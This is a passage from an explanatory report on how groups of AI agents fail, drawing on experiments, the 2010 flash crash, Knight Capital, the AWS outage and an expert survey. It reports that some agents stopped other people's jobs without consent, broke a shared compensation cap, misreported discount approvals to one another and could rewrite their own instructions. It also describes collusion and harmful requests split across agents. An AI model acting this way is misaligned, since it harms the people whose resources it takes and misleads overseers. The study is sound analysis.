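The safety lead's power to change any file conflicts with the advice to give each agent narrow permissions. But narrow roles also carry a risk, since the coders who ignored a failing program were staying within their assigned tasks. The retailer could get some of the benefits of both broad oversight and narrow permissions by making one agent in Design C responsible for total stock and giving it only the power to hold an order.

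### One agent per person

Unlike the coders, who shared a goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for different people and competed for the same resource. The study compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with teams in which each person had their own agent. Only some teams' agents could message each other. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement.

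The coordinator did better in all four settings. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with teams that could send messages:

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share test machines before a release | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
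| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and give their details over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the fourth setting, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled that request about twice as often as the teams did.

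The reasons differed by setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Timing was a large part of the problem in the group orders. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of them, because it often ordered before reading its messages. It honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request was in view, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

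Letting agents message each other did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could not message succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, against 69.5 per cent for those that could. The teams without messaging still had the calendar and shared patient notes, which were evidently enough. In the computing setting, where there was no such shared record, Opus 5 teams without messaging reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value.

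Several remedies let the teams overtake the coordinator, but no single remedy worked everywhere:

- With the computing budget, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value took Claude teams past the coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not in groups of sixteen.
- In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. When the experimenters reran failed Opus 5 cases, 47.4 per cent succeeded with a lead and 45.5 per cent with no change at all. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 per cent.
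- At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. This comparison flatters the teams, because the coordinator worked without the added instructions.

A group's total score can also hide harm to its members. In the computing setting, agents running OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A language model judged whether people had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

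The coordinator has every request in one place, so the experiment changes both the number of agents and the spread of information at once, and can't show which matters more. A coordinator also isn't always available, since customers of different companies are unlikely to hand their requests to one shared agent.

### Five permitted payments and one broken limit

Agents can also break a company's rule while each stays within its own permissions. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated workplaces to study such failures. They count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents interacted and how that interaction led to the violation, since one agent could have broken the rule alone.

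In one workplace, five agents deal with the same customer in turn, handling support, customer retention, billing, service recovery and escalated complaints. The customer's total compensation must stay within $40 a quarter, and a finance agent reviews any payment above the paying agent's own limit. Suppose each agent's limit is $20.

1. The support agent pays the customer $15 for a late delivery. The total is $15.
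2. The retention agent adds $15 to stop the customer from leaving. The total is $30.
3. The billing agent credits $15 for a disputed charge. The total is $45.

No payment needed finance's approval, but the company is already $5 over its cap and two agents have yet to act. If all five agents paid their $20 limit once, the total would be $100. To guarantee the cap through individual limits alone, the company would have to limit each agent to $8 per customer per quarter, and even the first $15 payment would then need approval.

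The agents exceeded the cap in this way in 47 of 60 runs. Each of the ten models was run six times, and all of them exceeded it at least once, several in every run. Each agent could have found the information it needed by looking up the customer's earlier payments. Under stronger pressure to meet performance targets, the agents looked up these payments less often and paid out more.

Looking up the total would not always be enough. If the agents have already spent $25 and two of them check the total at the same moment, each may see room for another $15, and together they bring the total to $55. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. It gives two solutions. A shared ledger can check the total at the moment of each payment, or the company can divide the budget into fixed quotas that add up to the cap. Quotas are simpler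 but less flexible, because one agent cannot use what another has left over.

Ma and colleagues then tried to repair the workplaces automatically. One AI agent read the record of a failed run and located the fault, another changed the workflow's controls, and a third reviewed the change before the workplace ran again. The models doing the work stayed the same. After the repair, none of 20 runs exceeded the compensation cap. Across all five workplaces, the original failure returned in 3 of 100 runs. All three were in a sales workflow where agents misreported to one another whether the company had approved a discount.

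New audits of the 100 repaired runs also found 30 other problems, nine of them in the compensation workflow. Some may have existed before the repairs, and two were unconfirmed leads. But an organisation that checked only for the failure it had repaired would have missed all of them.

The simulations were built to make these failures possible, so 47 in 60 is not an estimate of how often real service agents overspend. The compensation test also had no single-agent version. One agent handling all five contacts might have remembered the earlier payments, or it might have overspent under the same pressure.

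### Agents that all choose alike

The service agents overspent one after another, but a shared limit can also break when many agents react to the same event in the same way, which is usually called herding. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that may each order up to $50,000, in a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. On an ordinary day, their orders stay well within that limit. But when a warning of rising prices reaches all fifty, buying immediately makes sense for each one. In the example, checks on individual orders let the total overrun the limit 2.4-fold, while a shared ledger keeps it within the limit.

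*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that separates herding from poor individual choices. Groups of nine agents with a shared record chose which resource to request, and each group could complete at most eight jobs. Some groups received no extra information. In others, all nine agents received the same number, or each received a different one. The two conditions with numbers had 24 groups each and used the same set of prompts overall, so they differed only in how the numbers were spread across groups.

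| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

With the model Sol, the most popular resource received 160 of 216 requests when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 of 216 when they had different numbers. Different numbers did not improve the agents' choices, but they made agents in the same group less likely to make the same choice. The model Haiku chose the popular resource in every condition, so the numbers had no effect on its choices.

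This is a common-cause failure, and it takes little effort to fix. A retailer with one ordering agent per shop, all using the same model and reading the same supplier alerts, could give each agent a different time to order. It would have to check that the agents respond to the difference, because the Haiku agents did not.

### Complexity or bad design?

The studies varied different things, which limits what they can show together.

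| Study | Number of agents | Structure | Equal computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9, with two models | Five structures | Approximately |
| Cemri and colleagues | Not varied | Seven frameworks, not matched | No |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 1 against 9 | Many versions of one team | No |
| Paliskara and colleagues | 1 against 4 to 52 | With and without messages or a lead | No |
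| Ma and colleagues | Not varied | Before and after repair | No |
| *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* | Always 9 | Same structure, different inputs | Same set of prompts |

Most of the harm in these experiments came from particular designs, such as a limit that nobody enforced or a job that nobody was responsible for, rather than from having more agents in itself. Teams with the same number of workers did far better than single agents in financial analysis but far worse in Minecraft, so adding agents was not consistently harmful. A safety lead, a rule about unread messages and a set of different numbers each removed much of a team's disadvantage without removing any agents, and the lead in the computing experiment was an extra agent.

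But complexity also means that a system is hard to predict from its parts, and the evidence for this is stronger. The same model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. A lead agent helped with a computing budget but had no effect on a food order. A designer could explain these results afterwards but would have had trouble predicting them. The results are a good reason to test a team as a whole before using it, but only weak evidence that it will fail.

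The experimenters also chose tasks with conflicting goals or scarce resources, because a team with nothing to disagree about would have shown them little. The failure rates they measured are therefore probably higher than a shop would see in an ordinary week. But the tests were too easy in another respect, because none of them sent a team's decisions to customers and returned the results days later as new data. None could therefore have produced the detergent surplus.

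## Failures of interacting automated systems in use

Financial markets and data centres have run interacting programs for years. Unlike the teams in those experiments, these programs act on the outside world and react to the results. Three of their failures have unusually detailed public records: the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, a trading loss at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. None involved language models, but the records show how each failure spread and what stopped it, sometimes to the second.

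### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No news explained the fall, which temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the events of 6 May 2010. Their staff published their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff's account at length. A second paper with the same title, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), adds details from the exchange's own order data. Much of the activity was in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the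 S&P 500 index of large US companies. Times are given in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The market is already nervous, and buyers are becoming scarce. |
| After 2:32 | High-frequency traders and others buy the contracts at first. Some of them sell shares at the same time, which passes the pressure on to the stock market. |
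| 2:41 | Prices begin to fall steeply. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remain, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange pauses E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover. |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which cost $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent. They are back at $39.51 a minute later. |
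| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading made the program sell faster, and its sales added to the trading, which could create a feedback loop.

A rough calculation suggests that this loop was not enough by itself. Suppose each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, including the original sale. The loop's gain would be 0.09m, which is above 1 only if m is more than 11. For m to be that high, other traders would have had to trade the same contracts among themselves many times.

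In other loops, falling prices led to further falls. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another sale. Falling prices can also drive away the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell minutes later, because these traders can hold only a limited amount. Kirilenko and colleagues found that together they never held more than about 6,000 E-minis, far fewer than the 75,000 in a single order.

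They also found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed, while slower market makers did. The high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way as on the three previous days. A test of their programs on an ordinary day could therefore have shown the same behaviour as on 6 May and given no warning. The forecasting agent in Design C has the same problem.

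### What the five-second pause did

The pause came from Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard that triggers when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent at the time. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through. An auction then sets a new starting price. The pause interrupts the cycle in which sales trigger stop orders that lead to more sales, and it gives buyers time to return before the next sale.

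But the pause covered only the E-mini, and the trouble had already spread to individual shares. Stop-loss orders kept selling them into a market with few buyers, while some other prices rose absurdly, with Apple briefly trading at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

It is also uncertain how much the pause contributed to the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust their data and returned once they could tell from the labels which reports were old. Aldrich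 and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

### Disagreement about the causes

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders without intending to trade. His alleged sell orders were large but priced well above the market so that nobody would accept them. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full set of E-mini orders and found a build-up consistent with the accusation, but they also found that orders that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash, and that a nervous market and the large selling program were enough to explain it. Without access to the trading programs, they could not rule out that some had reacted to the distant orders.

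Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in trading between markets. Traders normally buy a share or contract where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices aligned and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this trading broke down before the crash, and that the stocks affected first were also the first to crash. The large seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. They call their evidence "suggestive" in the research paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, and Yueshen accepts that the true cause is still unknown.

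If they are right, the usual advice to loosen the coupling between parts needs a qualification, because the links between markets that spread the selling pressure also spread the buying that could absorb it. An organisation that cut every link between its agents might likewise lose a balancing loop along with a harmful one. In Design C, for example, the price cut that inflates the forecast also helps to clear the surplus.

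### Circuit breakers after 2010

Circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall, had existed in US markets since October 1988 but did not trigger in the flash crash (WatersTechnology, *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*). The lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent.

Regulators first dealt with individual stocks. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved rules requiring exchanges to pause trading in certain stocks whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, 2012) describes two further changes, which the SEC approved on 31 May 2012.

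- Limit up-limit down prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. Such a band would have blocked the one-cent Accenture trades. The bands double in width near the end of the day for most large stocks, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*.
- The market-wide thresholds dropped from 10, 20 and 30 per cent to 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous day's close, and the S&P 500 replaced the Dow as the measure. Halts that do not close the market for the day now last 15 minutes, instead of up to two hours.

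The 2010 fall would probably have reached the new 7 per cent threshold. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020, according to the broker TD Ameritrade. These halts show that the new rules trigger, but not how prices would have moved without them.

A price band blocks an absurd trade without anybody having to understand its cause, so it is more useful when a loop is too fast for people to follow. A halt gives people time to work out what is happening, which is more useful when they can learn something during the pause.

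### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code on one server, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The old code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It stopped when a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

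1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began to send staff emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
3. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.
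4. Senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring tool fell behind.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg then started running on those as well.
6. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped sending orders.

By then, 212 customer orders had led to about 4 million trades. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares, most of which it did not own. Its loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

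Interaction caused fairly little of this. If the eighth server had been Knight's only server, it would still have sent a flood of orders. The problem was a missing balancing loop, not a reinforcing one. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the server. The SEC thought a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the event.

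Interaction played a larger part in the failed repair. The staff went back to the previous version, which is a standard response to a bad release and would have been sensible if that version had been safe. But the reused setting meant different things in the new and old code, so the repair made seven working servers faulty. The staff were acting on a mistaken understanding of the system, which Leveson would call a faulty process model.

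The Knight case is therefore weak evidence that complexity causes failures, but it is a good reason not to treat a low complexity grade as a substitute for a way to stop the system. A simple program that acts quickly and has access to a lot of money can do enormous damage. Knight had some useful controls, including an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, but none where these orders left the firm. Its price limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

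Knight could have found the gap after an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Two programs and one address record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began when two copies of the same program each performed a normal operation at the wrong moment. AWS rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its customers in one large region lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need.

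Software finds DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and three programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. The Enactors work independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails.

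1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began to apply it. It met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. That faster Enactor then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from the start was now out of date.
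5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers regained their connections over the next 15 minutes.

Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. Testing one Enactor could not have revealed it, since the failure needed two Enactors and a long delay. Service agents that check a customer's total compensation at the same moment have the same problem, because a check at the start of a job is not enough if what was checked can change before the job ends.

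The Enactors also fit Sagan's warning about redundancy, because AWS ran several to make the system more reliable and the extra copies made the conflict possible. It is unclear whether a single Enactor would have been safer overall, because AWS's summary does not include how many outages the spare Enactors had prevented.

### Recovery created more work

DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours, but according to AWS, the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began. The recovery helped cause the problems that took up most of that time.

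EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a management program that renews a lease on each physical machine every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew a huge number of them at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the work finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the queue could not clear. In the cascade calculation, this corresponds to an R of about 1.

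AWS had no established procedure for this failure. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other fixes, engineers limited new requests and began restarting the management program's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual servers could then start, but many had no working network connection because another program had a backlog of settings to send out. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, regularly check that each server is healthy. These checks failed on healthy servers whose settings had not yet arrived, so the load balancers removed those servers, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered an automatic safeguard that took even more capacity out of service.

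Engineers ended that loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the safeguard, and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual servers had recovered. People who run an automated system may therefore need to be able to turn off its safeguards as well as its ordinary functions, and to know when doing so is safe.

A smaller fault that night affected AWS's support site. The site switched to another region as planned, but a program that supplies account details began to return invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that program if it failed to answer, but not if it gave an invalid answer. A failing language-model agent will often still return a fluent reply, so a backup triggered only by silence or an error message may never start.

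The outage interrupted Amazon's own video and music services and crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS gave no figure for the financial loss. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer may remove, a control that slows new work when a queue grows, and new tests of EC2's recovery process. The capacity limit and the queue control should help even if the next overload has a different cause.

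The retailer could have the same problem after a much smaller outage. Suppose Design C's ordering agent is offline for a day while the shop adds a request for detergent to its queue every hour. If the agent then processes all 24 requests, it orders the same missing stock 24 times. It would be more sensible for the agent to discard the old requests when it restarts and check the current stock.

### Language-model agents in live use

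There is little public evidence of deployed language-model agents causing problems for each other, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found. Failures by one agent working alone are easier to find, but an incident is relevant here only if one agent's output changed what another agent did.

One reason is that, according to Reid and colleagues, few organisations had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. Another is that these failures can look like ordinary business losses. A shop with too much detergent would probably blame a poor forecast and mark the stock down. To recognise an interaction failure, somebody would need a record of what each agent had read before it acted, and a reason to examine it.

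The three older cases became public for reasons that would rarely apply to such a shop. Regulators had power over the markets, and the exchange gave the CFTC transaction records that identified each account. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers. Anyone who looked could see the Amazon book-price loop. A company whose agents waste money internally has little reason to publish the details.

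Researchers can partly fill this gap by running agents in live conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied six agents connected to Discord, a chat service, with four on one server and two on another. Each agent shared its server with its owner and, in some cases, with other agents and people. The agents handled their own email, answering routine messages and referring suspicious ones to their owners.

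The agents could run any command on their computers, in some cases as administrators, and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. If one agent persuades another to change its instructions, the effect can last long after the conversation ends, and an investigator who reads only the later messages would miss the cause.

The agents failed often, but a lone agent could also have had many of these failures, so the overall failure rate does not show how much risk came from the connections between agents. The agents also sometimes managed difficult jobs. One fully set up an email service over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistakes.

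*Agents of Chaos* is closer to real use than the simulated workplaces, because its agents had real accounts and dealt with real people. But it studied only a few agents, which researchers set up with almost no restrictions. A company that followed IMDA's advice would give its agents far fewer permissions, so it can use the study to identify failures to test for, but not to estimate how many to expect.

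### Counting only the failures

A single good case report is enough to prove that something can happen. The AWS outage shows that independent programs can undo each other's work even with a check that looks correct, and the flash crash shows that trading can collapse while high-frequency traders keep to their usual pattern.

Case reports cannot show how likely such failures are, because nobody counts the systems that ran safely. Three serious failures would be a rate of 1 per cent among 300 complex systems, but one in a million among 3 million. Nobody counts simple systems with similar jobs and stakes either, so the two kinds cannot be compared.

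Aldrich and colleagues compare the flash crash with 9 August 2011, when the E-mini's exchange handled a record number of messages. Markets were under similar stress on both days, and prices followed a similar path during the hour around the time of the crash, but on 9 August they did not suddenly collapse. Heavy traffic among many programs was evidently not enough to cause a crash. However, the comparison covers only one other day, and exchanges had by then introduced trading pauses for individual stocks.

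Case reports also tend to cover large failures with a clear story. Hindsight makes the story seem clearer, since an investigator who knows that Knight lost $460 million will naturally see the 97 emails as a warning. Knight's staff probably received many other automatic emails that did not indicate a problem. The flash crash shows that a large failure can lack a clear story, because researchers with millisecond data still disagree about its cause.

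The failure mechanisms that depend on timing and connections should also occur with language-model agents, because any software agent can act on an outdated check or flood a recovering service with repeated requests. But they may occur more or less often than in other software. A language-model agent might notice that an order makes no sense and ask a person about it, which Power Peg could not do. It might also invent a plausible reason to continue, and its responses might vary between runs, which would make failures harder to reproduce.

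Better estimates would need records of uneventful operation as well as accidents. A company could start by logging how long each group of agents has run, how often people had to step in, and which faults a limit stopped before they did harm. If many companies pooled these logs, researchers could compare systems like Design B with systems like Design C without waiting for a disaster in either.

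## Expert surveys, taxonomies and scenario studies

Until companies pool their incident records, expert judgement is one of the few ways to estimate the risk of failures that have rarely or never happened. Experts can draw on evidence from neighbouring fields and consider systems that nobody has built yet, but they can also copy each other or defer to a famous colleague. Delphi studies are designed to limit this. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers over several rounds. This can clear up disagreements caused only by different readings of a question, but it can't supply the missing incident counts.

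### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025. The researchers emailed experts from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or by nomination, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

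Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. One expert first rated education as minimally vulnerable to these risks, then changed the rating to highly vulnerable after reading other people's comments.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was in the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

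| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. They also chose up to three risks that most concerned them.

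In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert divides 100 points among five severity levels, numbered from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The levels get 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, respectively. Multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results gives an average severity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

### Multi-agent risks in the ranking

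Multi-agent risks ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern. Assuming no new safeguards, experts gave the five most severe risks average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so multi-agent risks averaged at most 3.44. Fewer than 22 per cent of experts chose multi-agent risks as a top concern. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophe from these risks at between 5 and 10 per cent on average, compared with 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

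Ranking outside the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separated the first risk from the fifth. The category is also much broader than system complexity. It includes conflict and collusion between agents, new security weaknesses and a lack of trust, as well as cascading failures. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If so, some of the harm these systems cause would count under other headings, such as cyberattacks or unreliable AI.

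The scale is also a poor fit for decisions within one company. Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million would count as severe, while a warehouse full of detergent would probably be negligible or minor. The retailer can't use the 5 to 10 per cent figure as the chance that Design C will fail, because that figure refers to a disaster somewhere in the world by 2030.

### What the averages hide

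Saeri and colleagues found that experts' averages clustered around "substantial", but that the experts differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. Experts can disagree about this and still have the same average. One who puts all 100 points on "substantial" has an average of 3, and so does one who splits them equally between "negligible" and "catastrophic".

The published confidence intervals measure uncertainty in the average estimate, not the spread of opinion. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe without new safeguards was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4. Many individual answers could lie outside that interval.

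Experts also disagreed about who should deal with multi-agent risks. One considered the companies that run networks between agents highly responsible, because they could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreements are largely about values. More data could show where a failure started, but people might still disagree about who should have prevented it.

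The probabilities may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks closest to their own work. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but a gap that large could mean a probability of 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

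The risks also overlap. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings, the combined chance could be much closer to 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. The study did not collect an estimate of the combined probability. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the percentages summarise what experts believe, not how often such disasters happen.

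### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A taxonomy can help an assessor look for different failures separately, even if nobody knows how often each occurs. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail, according to what the agents are trying to achieve:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but their actions don't fit together. The detergent surplus belongs here, because all three agents work for the same shop.
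- Conflict occurs when agents have competing goals and end up with a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. Two retailers' agents might keep outbidding each other for a supplier's last pallet.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a way that people don't want. The same two retailers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so.

These categories matter because a remedy for one can make another worse. Better communication would probably help agents that miscoordinate, but it could also help competing sellers collude.

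Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures. Network effects and destabilising dynamics are the most closely related to complexity. The table lists the other five, with invented examples.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | The pricing agent knows about a discount that the forecasting agent doesn't |
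| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | A shop keeps the sales agent that earns most, which is the one that misleads customers |
| Commitment problems | Agents can't make promises that others trust, or can't abandon a bad promise | A supplier's agent refuses to reserve stock because the buyer's agent might cancel |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents that can each do one step of a fraud complete it together |
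| Multi-agent security | Connections create new ways to attack | An attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts for different agents |

### How the network changes the risk

Network effects are changes in a group's behaviour caused by how its members are connected. They include the spread of errors and the weaknesses shared by agents that use the same model, both of which the earlier calculations cover. Hammond and colleagues add that the network itself can change.

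Suppose a company has two separate groups of five agents, and every agent can message the others in its group. There are 20 links, and an error can reach at most four other agents. Then one agent starts consulting an agent in the other group because it replies faster. This adds only one link, but an error can now reach nine other agents. Agents could also drop a useful link. An agent that places orders, for example, could stop consulting one that often objects to large orders. If agents can choose whom to contact, the diagram of links that the company approved may soon be out of date.

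### Five kinds of unstable behaviour

Two of the five destabilising dynamics that Hammond and colleagues describe are feedback loops and cycles, such as those of the Q-learning programs that keep adjusting to each other. A long enough test can reveal either of these, but the other three are harder to detect.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two runs that began almost identically look nothing alike. If the difference doubles every round, a difference of one unit becomes 1,024 units after ten rounds, and measuring the starting stock ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only three or four rounds. But a chaotic system can still stay within fixed limits, so a cap on total stock may work even when nobody can predict next week's stock.

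A phase transition is a sudden change in behaviour after a small change in conditions. In the earlier cascade model, errors can keep spreading once R exceeds 1. If each error reaches three agents, R rises from 0.99 to 1.02 when each agent's chance of accepting the error rises from 0.33 to 0.34. A test at 0.33 would therefore not reveal that errors could keep spreading if a model update raised the chance to 0.34.

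Distributional shift occurs when an agent meets conditions unlike those in its training or tests. In a group, other agents can cause this shift. If a retailer tested its forecasting agent with weekly price changes and then bought a pricing agent that acts every hour, the forecasting agent would face untested conditions even though nobody had changed it.

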